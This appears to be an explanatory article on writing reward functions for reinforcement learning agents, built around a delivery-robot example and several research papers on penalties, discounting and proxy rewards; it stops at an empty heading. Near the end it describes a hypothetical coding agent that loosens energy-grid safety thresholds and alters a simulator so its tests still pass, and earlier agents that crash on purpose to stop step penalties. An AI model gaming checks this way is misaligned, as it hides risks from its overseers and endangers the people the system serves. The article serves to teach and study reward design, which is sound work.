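# Writing a reward function for a reinforcement learning agent, and whether one number can capture everything that matters

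## What a reward function is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. The agent has no other measure of which outcomes are better, so whoever writes the rule determines what the agent will learn to do. In board games the rule is largely ready-made, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For most other jobs, somebody has to translate a goal stated in ordinary language, such as "reach the goal, and do not walk into walls", into arithmetic.

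### States, actions and policies

A small delivery robot might work on one floor of an office building, where it collects a parcel in the mail room and should bring it to a particular office without driving into walls. The floor is divided into 200 square cells, and the robot makes one move at a time, north, south, east or west. These four moves are its *actions*. The *state* is the information about the situation that the robot uses to choose an action. Here it is the robot's cell and whether it still carries the parcel, which makes 400 states. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may always choose the same action in a given state ("in this cell, go east"), or it may give each action a probability.

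Each action leads to a new state, though not always the intended one, because wheels slip and doors stick. Suppose the probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the robot got there. Then the states, the actions, these probabilities and the reward function form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

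The condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because it mostly affects how much the author puts into the state. If the robot's motor overheats after a long stretch of carpet, the cell alone is no longer enough to predict what the next move will do, and the author can add the motor's temperature to the state. In principle this always works, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because the state can include the entire past, but it makes the set of states much larger. If the robot cannot see the state and has only, say, a camera image of a door that could belong to several corridors, it has to act on its record of past observations.

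The reward function R(s, a, s′) takes the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns one number. For the robot it might look like this:

| What happens in the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| An ordinary move | −1 |
| A move that ends against a wall | −6 |
| A move over a raised door sill, which jolts the parcel | −3 |
| A move into the right office with the parcel | +20 |

The numbers in the table are placeholders, and choosing the size of the wall penalty takes a separate calculation. The table's form matters more here. The next state has to be an input because a collision can be detected only from it, when the robot has tried to go east and is still in the same cell. The reward depends only on the latest step, which makes it a *Markov reward*. It is also a *scalar* reward because it combines delivery, time, jolts and collisions into a single number. Each such measured aspect of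 an outcome is called an *attribute*.

The robot does not need to know the table. It moves, receives −1 or −6, and learns from these numbers. In their slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto count the reward computation as part of the agent's environment, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

### The agent maximises a sum

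Two routes lead from the junction outside the mail room to the office. The short one takes four moves and starts by crossing the raised sill, which scores −3. The long one goes around the building in ten ordinary moves. A robot that considered only the next step's score would take the long route, because −1 is better than −3. Reinforcement learning algorithms compare total scores instead. The short route totals 15 (−3, −1, −1 and +20) and the long route totals 11 (nine moves at −1, then +20), so the short route is better despite its worse first step.

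The total over a run is the *return*. In its general form it includes a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. If r₁ is the reward of the first step, r₂ that of the second, and the run has n steps, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. With γ = 0 only the first step counts, and the robot again prefers −1 to −3. Values in between can also change which route has the higher return. At γ = 0.9 the short route returns about 9.9 and the long one about 1.6. At γ = 0.4 they return about −2.3 and −1.7, so the long route wins, because the +20 at the end of either route is heavily discounted while the sill penalty comes on the first step and isn't discounted at all. The preferred route changes near γ = 0.45. Changing γ therefore changes the task, even if the reward table stays the same.

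Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. First, the sum of rewards can be infinite if a run never ends, but it stays finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Second, a discount favours reaching the goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run breaks off at the next step, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, that is two seconds. A delivery that takes a minute would then take 600 steps, and its final reward would be multiplied by 0.95 to the power of 600, which is practically zero. A γ that suits a robot choosing one move per cell can therefore be useless for one that adjusts its wheels ten times a second.

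When outcomes depend on chance, the agent's aim is a policy with the highest *expected return*, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot tips over on the sill one time in ten, which ends the run with a reward of −30. Without discounting, the policy of taking the short route then has an expected return of 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (−30) = 10.5. The long route, where the robot never tips over, still has 11 and is now the better policy. It can still do worse on a single run, because the short route returns 15 whenever the robot stays upright.

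### Scoring a run and scoring a step

The manager of the building probably doesn't think in steps. She might read the robot's log in the evening and give each delivery a mark. Her marks would define a *utility function*, which scores a whole run without assigning a value to any single move. Knox, Allievi and colleagues make the same distinction in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). A utility function maps a complete trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) to a number, while a reward function maps one transition to a number. Adding up the rewards gives the return, which is itself a utility function.

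Adding up per-step rewards can't reproduce every way of scoring a run. The manager may find that one jolt does a parcel little harm but a second tends to break it, so she takes off 2 points for the first and 10 for the second. The table above has to subtract the same amount for every jolt, because a jolt is the same transition whether or not another came before it. If the author adds an entry to the state that records whether the parcel has already been jolted, the two jolts become different transitions and can have different rewards. Which utilities a Markov reward can reproduce, and how much extra state that requires, is a large question.

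Whole runs are also easier than single steps for the person writing the reward function to judge. Knox and colleagues mostly discuss utility functions because they find the consequences of a score for runs easier to analyse than those of a score for steps. The robot's table is a small example of the difficulty with steps. None of its four lines looks like a decision about routes, yet together with γ and the risk of tipping over they determine which way the robot goes.

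Other fields use the same construction under other names. In control theory and motion planning, the per-step number is a *cost*, which is the reward multiplied by −1, so engineers minimise total cost where reinforcement learning researchers maximise total reward. A control engineer would also call the robot's decision rule the controller and the building the plant. The difficulties of choosing the numbers remain, so Knox and colleagues offer their advice on rewards to designers of cost functions as well.

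### The reward hypothesis

So far the sum of rewards has been a convenient device, but Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, claimed that any goal can be described in terms of it. On a web page entitled "The reward hypothesis", he wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising an expected total, where the total adds up a scalar reward signal that the agent receives. The bibliography of *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) dates the page to 2004. Lecture slides entitled *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) credit the sentence jointly to Sutton and to a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman.

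Every part of the sentence except the word "all" has a counterpart in the robot example. The signal is scalar because each step yields one number, and the robot receives that number rather than producing it itself. The sum of these numbers is the return, and its expected value averages over chance events such as slipping wheels and sticking doors. The word "all" extends the hypothesis beyond the parcel and the walls to any other goal that anybody could have for the robot or for themselves.

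In their slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". The assumption that it is adequate has nonetheless become so established in the field that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of its three dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the assumption matters. John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that is right, and if every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough for building AI. The same paper works out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It also separates Sutton's claim, which is about what goals are, from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver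 and colleagues, which is about where intelligence and its abilities come from.

### Finding a reward, and whether there is one to find

Whether the author can write down the right reward for the robot is a separate question from whether a right reward exists.

A reward function can be "right" in two senses. In the weaker sense, the policy with the highest expected return is one that the manager would choose. In the stricter sense, expected return ranks all policies, including the bad ones, as she would. In both senses, the preferences that count are hers, not the robot's. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which a designer holds the goal and a different agent maximises the reward. Most practical work is of this kind.

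Proving that a right reward exists does not settle the practical problem of writing one, as the proofs themselves show. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains the simplest proof. Suppose the goal is a particular behaviour, defined by one correct action for every state, and the reward is +1 whenever the robot takes the correct action and −1 whenever it takes any other. Over a fixed number of steps, no behaviour scores higher than taking the correct action every time, so a right reward exists in the modest sense. But to write it down, the author must fill in the correct action for all 400 states, and an author who could do that could program the robot directly and skip the learning. The reward is also a poor one in the stricter sense. It gives −1 for both a harmless detour and driving into a wall, so it does not steer a robot that has learned the behaviour imperfectly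 towards the milder mistake.

Bowling and colleagues give a construction that does better on the last point. It starts from a utility function u that assigns a number to every history, that is, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. The reward for a step is the amount by which that step changes the utility: u of the history with the step, minus u of the history without it. If h₀ is the empty history and hₙ the history after n steps, the rewards add up to

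[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀)

The middle terms cancel, so the return equals the run's utility up to a constant. On the short route, if the utility is 0 before the first move and then −3, −4, −5 and 15 after successive moves, the differences are −3, −1, −1 and +20, as in the table.

This works for any utility function, so it proves that a matching reward exists, but it is useless as a design method because the author has to know u beforehand. That includes the utility of half-finished deliveries as well as finished ones, and few managers could say what a parcel is worth three cells short of the door. There are also a great many histories, since ten moves with four choices each allow more than a million sequences of actions. The resulting reward generally depends on the whole history, so it need not be a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues add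 that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

Both constructions therefore require an input that the author lacks. The author usually has a rough idea of a good delivery, firm opinions about particular bad ones, and a blank table. Knox and colleagues write that the correct reward function is "rarely clear" in practice, and note that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on designing one where no measure of performance already exists. The usual result is a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for the *true reward* that would express what the designer wants.

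A robot may misbehave for either reason, and the repairs differ. If it goes the long way round because the author set the sill at −30 when −3 would have matched the manager's view, the table can hold a correct reward and the author has to change one number. If the manager minds the second jolt more than the first and the state keeps no record of jolts, no choice of numbers in the table will reproduce her marks.

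## How large to make the penalty for hitting a wall

The −6 for a collision in the robot's table was a placeholder. It is hard to choose a well-founded number because the table counts in moves, and nobody knows how many moves a scuffed wall is worth. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) make the same point about money in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. In their view, reward functions work best when the designer can express the utility of every action and outcome in one consistent unit, such as time, money or energy, but it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

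The 1 point the robot loses on every move is already part of the penalty for hitting a wall. A robot that drives against a wall and stays in the same cell loses that point and gets no nearer the office, even if the author never mentions walls. If the wall only blocks the robot, that is enough. *MDP*, Hahsler's worked version of a textbook exercise, treats walls this way. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, and the agent loses 0.04, as it does on any other move. The author needs a separate penalty only for damage, such as scraped paint or a cracked parcel. Of the 6 points in the table, 1 is for the lost move and 5 are for the damage. An author who adds a penalty merely to stop the robot wasting time against walls penalizes that time twice.

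### Pricing a scrape in steps

Suppose a delivery pays 10, every step costs 1, and there is no discounting. The short route takes four steps, with a 0.2 chance of one scrape that costs c. The long route takes eight steps and carries no risk. The robot can also park where it is, which ends the run at 0. The expected returns are

short route: 10 − 4 − 0.2c = 6 − 0.2c

long route: 10 − 8 = 2

parking: 0

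The short route scores higher when 6 − 0.2c is more than 2, so the robot takes it when c is below 20 and takes the long route when c is above 20. If somebody locks a door on the long route, the only alternative is parking. The robot then takes the short route when c is below 30 and parks when c is above 30.

| Cost of a scrape (c) | Short route | Long route | Choice with both routes open | Choice with the long route closed |
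|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | short | short |
| 25 | 1 | 2 | long | short |
| 40 | −2 | 2 | long | park |

The figure 20 is the four extra steps of the long route divided by the 0.2 chance of a scrape that they avoid. So c is the number of extra steps the robot should drive to avoid one certain scrape, a number the manager can give. If repainting costs £5 and a step of robot time costs 20 pence, c is 25. With that penalty the robot takes the long route, and risks the short one when the long one is closed.

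Only the ratios between the numbers matter, so doubling all of them changes no decision. Raising only the delivery reward, from 10 to 50, doesn't change which route the robot chooses, because it collects the reward on either. But if the long route is closed, the robot now gives up only when c exceeds 230.

Setting the penalty very high to be safe can stop the robot from moving at all. If the long route is perfectly safe, a penalty of 1,000 does no harm, and the robot takes that route just as it would at 25. But if the long route has a 1% chance of a scrape, its return becomes 2 − 0.01c, which is negative once the penalty c exceeds 200. At 1,000 the long route returns −8 and the short one −194, so the robot parks for good. Few real corridors are free of risk, and a manager who wants at most one scrape a month may do better to cap the number of scrapes than to set a penalty for them.

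The chance of a scrape can change too. Worn wheels might double it to 0.4 on the short route. The threshold between the routes then falls from 20 to 10, and a robot with c = 15 switches to the long route. If 15 accurately reflects the harm a scrape does, the switch is correct and the reward can stay as it is. But if the designer reached 15 by trying numbers until the robot took the short route, the switch is a fault and the designer has to search for a new number. Littman and colleagues object to reward functions because the values often need changing when the environment changes, so a designer may have to try several rewards and repeat the learning each time. Their objection is much stronger against a penalty tuned to produce a behaviour than against one based on an estimate of harm.

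### When a crash ends the run

So far, the robot has continued its delivery after scraping a wall, but many training set-ups end the run at a collision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), a survey of about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA, lists collision among the common conditions for ending a run. Ending the run also stops the penalty for each step, so an agent can sometimes lose less reward by crashing than by continuing.

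If standing still loses 1 point per step, as driving does, the robot can no longer park at 0. If a crash then ends the run with a penalty of 3, a robot 15 steps from the goal scores 10 − 15 = −5 by driving there and −3 by crashing, so it crashes. The same happens from every cell more than 13 steps away. A robot that starts closer delivers its parcel normally, so an author who tests only short deliveries will never see the fault.

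If the farthest cell is 40 steps from the goal, the designer can prevent deliberate crashes by setting the crash penalty above 30 or the delivery reward above 37. The designer can also let the run continue after a crash, so that each further step still carries a penalty, or restore the option of parking for a reward of 0. Parking stops the deliberate crashes, but the robot still won't deliver to any office more than 10 steps away.

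The same problem can arise when a car has to wait. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the car's path. If the reward function penalizes the car for failing to make progress, the penalties for a long wait can exceed the collision penalty, and the agent may drive into the obstacle rather than wait. At 1 point per second, the total exceeds a collision penalty of 50 after 50 seconds. Discounting limits this total. With γ = 0.99, even an endless wait adds up to only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so any larger collision penalty makes waiting the better choice.

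### Penalties that lie far ahead

Discounting also shrinks the collision penalty. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that lies 20 steps ahead counts as 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12. The robot will pick up a bulky second parcel for 13 points now, even if that parcel is certain to hit a door frame 20 steps later and incur the penalty of 100.

Moving the discount factor closer to 1 is a better remedy than raising the penalty, because discounting is what shrinks the distant penalty. With the discount factor unchanged, the author would have to set the penalty at about 820 to make the distant collision count as 100, and a collision on the next move would then count as 820. At γ = 0.99 the distant penalty keeps 82 of its 100 points, and at γ = 0.995 it keeps 90. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) used 0.995 for a simulated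 motorway car that chose one action per second, so a crash 20 seconds away kept most of its weight.

As with the door sill, the effect of γ depends on which consequence comes first. Braking or taking a detour reduces the reward immediately, while the collision it prevents would come later, so a low γ tends to favour the collision.

A γ near 1 can cause trouble of its own, as a small example from Littman and colleagues shows. Their designer does not price contacts with bad states at all. The task is to have the greatest possible chance of reaching the goal without a single contact. The agent chooses between two actions:

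- The first leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal, so it never succeeds.
- The second leads cleanly to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever.

For any p below 1 the second action is the right one. Littman and colleagues ask which penalty r per step in a bad state makes the agent choose it, if the goal pays 1 and γ is 0.8. An agent that stays in a bad state forever pays r + 0.8r + 0.8²r + …, which adds up to 5r. Counting from the step after the choice, the two returns are

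certain contact: 0.8 − r

possible slip: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The second is larger when r(1 − 5p) is more than 0.8p. With a slip chance of 0.1 this means that r must exceed 0.16. With a slip chance of 0.3 the bracket is negative and no penalty works, because the expected cost of the second action is 1.5r against 1r for the first. Raising r only widens the difference. (A negative penalty would satisfy the formula, but, as Littman and colleagues note, it amounts to rewarding the agent for bumping into things.)

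In general, a working penalty exists only if the slip chance p is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the better choice for distant collisions, p would have to be below 1%. The reward function penalizes every step of contact, while the designer cares only whether there was any contact. Littman and colleagues solve this in the same way as for the twice-jolted parcel, by letting the state record any earlier contact and penalizing only the first. At a slip chance of 0.3, any first-contact penalty above about 0.34 is then enough. They report the same phenomenon in large, natural state spaces.

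### One grid, five policies

A grid world in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook is the best-known demonstration that a small change in penalties can alter a whole policy. The grid has four columns and three rows, with one interior cell blocked. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the cell just below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is.

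The two shortest routes to the good exit each take five moves. One goes up the left side and along the top, and the other goes along the bottom and up through the gap between the blocked cell and the bad exit, where a sideways slip can end the run at −1. Whoever writes the reward function chooses only the reward for an ordinary step. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the best policy for five cases, which do not cover every possible value of that reward. For each case, the middle column of the table divides the 2-point difference between the exits by the penalty for a step, which gives the exchange rate used in the two-route example.

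| Reward per step | Steps worth the difference between the exits | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | fewer than 1.2 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | 4.7 to 23.5 | Take the shortest way to the good exit and accept the risk in the gap |
| −0.04 | 50 | From the bottom row, go back and around by the left side |
| −0.0221 to 0 | more than 90 | Take no risk at all, however long it takes |
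| above 0 | no limit | Avoid both exits and collect rewards forever |

The top row shows the crashing robot again. When the penalty for each step is large enough, the agent scores higher by crashing than by making a long drive. In the bottom row, the reward for each step is positive when it should be negative. A designer might give the agent a small reward for each step, perhaps for staying out of trouble, but the agent then never finishes.

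In the fourth row, an agent in the gap can avoid all risk of slipping into the bad exit by driving against the blocked cell. It bumps into the block four times on average before it slips up or down. This is the best policy only because a bump is penalized no more than any other step. Even at −0.04 it is a close second. Hahsler's computed values are 0.700 for driving straight on through the gap and 0.681 for pressing against the block once and then acting as well as possible.

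Suppose the author adds a damage penalty for every bump. Driving straight through the gap carries a one-in-nine chance of ending at −1 instead of getting away, which lowers the expected reward by about 0.22 compared with the good exit. If the penalty is more than about 0.06 per bump, four bumps are worse than that, so an agent in the gap will risk the bad exit to avoid hitting the wall. The wall penalty thus also affects how the agent treats every other danger near a wall, and the author has to set the penalties for all of them together.

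### Collision penalties in driving research

Nearly every designer of a reward function for a self-driving car has to set a collision penalty. It is among the most frequent reward terms in the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues surveyed, along with terms for speed and for keeping to the centre of the lane. Abouelazm and colleagues compare the forms it takes. The simplest is a fixed penalty x for any collision and zero otherwise. Many papers use this form, but it penalises a bump at walking pace as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The value of x is also hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards.

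Some designers therefore set different amounts for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed obstacles, or charge for the damage done. Damage is easy to read off in a simulator and extremely difficult to calculate on a real road. The speed at impact is easier to obtain, and one formula in the review uses it:

penalty = x × (speed² + 0.5)

Squaring the speed makes the penalty rise in step with the energy of the impact, and adding 0.5 ensures that even the gentlest touch is penalised. With speed in metres per second, the penalty is 1.5x for a contact at 1 m/s and 100.5x for one at 10 m/s. For the delivery robot, this would distinguish a brush against the skirting board from a crash at full speed, which the single −6 in its table can't do. Whoever writes the reward function still has to choose x, and has to choose it again if the unit of speed changes.

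All these forms treat a near miss the same as a safe drive. Other papers penalize risk before any contact, using the time to collision, which is the time left until the car would hit something if nobody changed course or speed. The penalty is zero above a threshold. Below it, the penalty is either constant or grows as the time runs out, for instance as 1 divided by the time to collision, so that half a second brings a penalty four times as large as two seconds. Time to collision identifies urgent situations better than distance does, because a short distance is often harmless. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a continuous risk term with a penalty for actual collisions that depends on severity and on who is hit. For the robot, the equivalent of the risk term would be a penalty for coming near a wall.

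The reward function that Makantasis and colleagues used for their motorway car shows what such a combination looks like with its numbers filled in. At each step it subtracts the following:

- 1 × a proximity term for each vehicle in the same lane, which grows exponentially as the gap closes
- 20 for each collision, where a gap at or below the minimum safe distance already counts as one
- 0.5 × the square of the difference between actual and desired speed
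- 0.01 × the square of the change in speed
- 0.01 for a change of lane

They found the weights by trial and error. Collisions have by far the largest weight, 20, compared with 0.5 for speed, but it is hard to tell from these weights how the car will trade speed against safety without working out specific cases. If the speeds are in metres per second, as the accelerations in the paper are, a car that drives 2 m/s too slowly loses 2 points every second, so in ten seconds behind a slow lorry it loses as many points as it would for a collision. A standing car with a desired speed of 20 m/s loses 200 points in a single second. This need not lead to crashes, because the car loses only 0.01 points for overtaking and can usually do so.

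Makantasis and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, making the speed weight so small that the car creeps along or doesn't move at all. In addition to the penalty, their software prevented the car from choosing lane changes that would lead to an immediate collision. They also added separate safety rules, because they believe no learned policy can guarantee a drive without collisions.

### Penalty sweeps in SafeLife

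The calculations for the delivery robot assume that it finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets. Real training doesn't guarantee this, so researchers sometimes train many agents with different penalties and compare the results. One such sweep used SafeLife, a benchmark that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Its levels are large grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) explains that each cell in the game comes to life, survives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent has a task to do as it moves through the grid, and a careless step can destroy patterns unrelated to that task, which is called a side effect. The baseline agents in *SafeLife 1.0* did their tasks well but caused a lot of side effects.

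The benchmark measures side effects after the run is over. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), it lets the world continue for a number of steps and averages over them, so that the patterns have time to settle. The benchmark can also give a penalty at every step of training, and Wainwright and Eckersley built this penalty into the reward. A coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty, as c does in the two-route example.

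Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for different values of λ on three tasks. In the hardest task, the agent had to create new patterns while fragile ones stood in the way. Some agents achieved a fairly high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both. The article also scores each agent overall as 75 times the reward plus up to 25 points for speed, minus 200 times the side effects. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, worse than an agent that does nothing.

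Removing patterns was easier, and overall scores were positive. Up to a λ of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference to performance or safety. Beyond that, performance dropped quickly, and soon afterwards side effects fell almost to zero because the agents had given up the task. The two-route example also has a sudden switch, at c = 20, but there the robot switches to a route that still delivers the parcel, whereas these agents did the equivalent of parking. In the transition, performance had already fallen but safety had not yet improved, so an author who tried values between the two extremes would not find a compromise in this task.

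The third task only required the agent to reach an exit. Each level had a region of fragile green patterns and a region of robust yellow ones, where new random growth soon covered any disturbance. This sweep varied the discount factor γ along with λ, because a higher γ might help agents find distant exits, but γ had only a weak effect on the overall score. Side effects shrank with larger penalties but remained substantial at every setting. No agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow region and avoid the green.

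These results come from one benchmark and one training method, and a better learning algorithm might find the yellow route with the same penalties. But they are a reason to check the training as well as the size of the penalty. If a robot keeps scraping the wall at every value of c that still lets it deliver, the penalty may be right and the training may have failed to find the long route. Driving that route once by remote control and adding up the rewards shows whether it scores higher than the robot's current behavior.

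## Consequences the reward does not mention

A designer can only penalize outcomes they have thought of. Suppose a tenant puts a vase in the middle of the delivery robot's corridor, and the robot's reward table penalizes scraped walls but not broken vases. Driving around the vase instead of through it takes one extra move, which loses 1 point, and brings the robot so close to the wall that it has a 10% chance of a scrape, which carries a 25-point penalty. The detour lowers the expected return by 3.5 points, so the robot drives through the vase and breaks it.

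The wall penalty makes this worse. Without it, the robot would save only 1 point by breaking the vase.

### A missing line counts as zero

A reward function that leaves out vases is equivalent to one that includes the line "broken vase: 0". Both return the same number for every step, so the robot learns the same behaviour from either, even though one author never thought about vases and the other decided they don't matter.

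*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that, in general, an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent may then cause a major disruption for a tiny gain.

The robot would behave differently if it treated the vase's value as unknown. If it assumed a one-in-four chance that the manager minds a broken vase as much as 40 extra moves, it would expect to lose 10 points by breaking the vase, so it would take the detour, which loses only 3.5 points.

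Zero is also a poor guess for the value of a change the reward doesn't mention. Amodei and colleagues argue that an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The author can add a line for the vase, but the same robot might short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. The table is a proxy for the manager's true reward, which has many more lines.

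### Pushing one attribute at the expense of another

A delivery robot that breaks a vase may still be worth having. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when leaving something out of the reward harms the human more than the agent's work helps. In their model, a fixed number of attributes describe the world, and the human's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits what is possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes. It then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

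For example, a robot splits a ten-hour day between x hours of deliveries and y hours of tidying, so x + y = 10. The manager's utility is √x + √y, so each extra hour of either job is worth less than the one before. The proxy reward counts only deliveries. The robot starts with 2 hours of deliveries and gradually shifts time to them from tidying.

| Deliveries (x) | Tidying (y) | Manager's utility |
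|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy keeps rising as x increases, but the manager gains only up to x = 5. Until then, she has good reason to think the proxy works well. At x = 8 she is back where she started, and beyond that she is worse off than before the robot changed anything.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if this process brings the world to a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If any tidying time were left, the robot could turn it into deliveries and score higher, so the state would not be final. This need not be a disaster. In the example, tidying time can't fall below zero, so utility can't fall below 3.16.

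The second theorem gives two conditions for much larger losses. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that give the human at least that much must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually drives the human's utility down to any given level, however low. Conversely, if the first condition fails, the robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without this guaranteed loss.

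Other utility functions show what each condition does. Let y be the condition of the building, which can go below zero, and let utility be −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ with the same constraint. At the start, with x = 2 and y = 8, utility is −0.14. If y can't fall below 0, utility ends at −1. If y can fall to −5, utility ends at about −148, and if y can fall to −10, at about −22,000. Let utility instead be 2x + y, so that a unit of x is always worth two of y. Increasing x from 2 to 10 raises utility from 12 to 20. The first condition does not hold here, and leaving out y does no harm.

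The result depends on competition between the attributes. If a vase is in nobody's way, leaving it out of the reward does it no harm. The result also requires the robot to keep optimising the same proxy until it can't improve it further, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the loss takes to appear. In the paper's example, a made-up recommendation system with four attributes, utility rises, levels off and falls, as in the table, whichever two attributes the designer puts in the proxy.

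Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two solutions within their model. In the first, the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe, but in the ten-hour day the robot would stay at 2 hours of deliveries, because every further hour has to come from tidying. In the second, the human changes the proxy during the work, which in the example means stopping the shift at x = 5.

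### How much a safe reward would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that the true reward is too complex to write down, and calculate how much information about it a proxy reward must contain to be safe. An outcome in their model can be a whole course of events, and the true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards score only outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them, which is what "consequentialist" means here.

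The paper defines a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an agent that understands its environment and maximises an arbitrary reward. It rearranges the world to suit that reward, and most such arrangements are bad for people. Marklund and colleagues consider settings where the second baseline scores far below the first, and they count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two.

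According to their main theorem, a proxy can keep the agent at or above the threshold only if it contains at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this probability is highest. D depends on the threshold v and on q, the expected score of the agent with the arbitrary reward plus half a standard deviation:

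D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would have to answer at least 4 million questions. If p is one in a billion, the designer would have to answer at least 4 billion.

The division by p is there because the designer needs contingency plans, having ranked the outcomes without knowing which will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, the agent goes through about a thousand outcomes before it finds one it can bring about. The designer therefore needs about a thousand safe outcomes at the top of the ranking.

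Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who notices either trick can forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list. They suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative guesses, and the bound is large only if they are roughly right.

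The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a broken vase in the corridor is bad would give no information about a broken vase in the lobby. A second theorem relaxes this a little by sorting outcomes into groups that share one reward, but the groups remain independent. The paper argues that the requirement can stay very large even then, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Human values have much more structure than independent groups, so the size of the bound for a real designer remains an open question.

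The theorem also assumes that the set of outcomes the agent could bring about gives no information about what is good. This assumption fails where people have already made many harmful outcomes hard to reach, for example with locks and circuit breakers. The theorem does not cover rewards that score actions, or a proxy that the designer keeps updating. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when developers train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further learning, as they do with many AI systems.

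A third theorem concerns weaker optimisation, in which the agent is penalised for moving away from the uninformed policies of the first baseline. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some strength of optimisation then do better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply. This proves that a useful middle setting exists but gives the designer no way to find it. The delivery robot, with its four moves, is far below the level of capability at issue in the paper.

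### Penalising disruption in general

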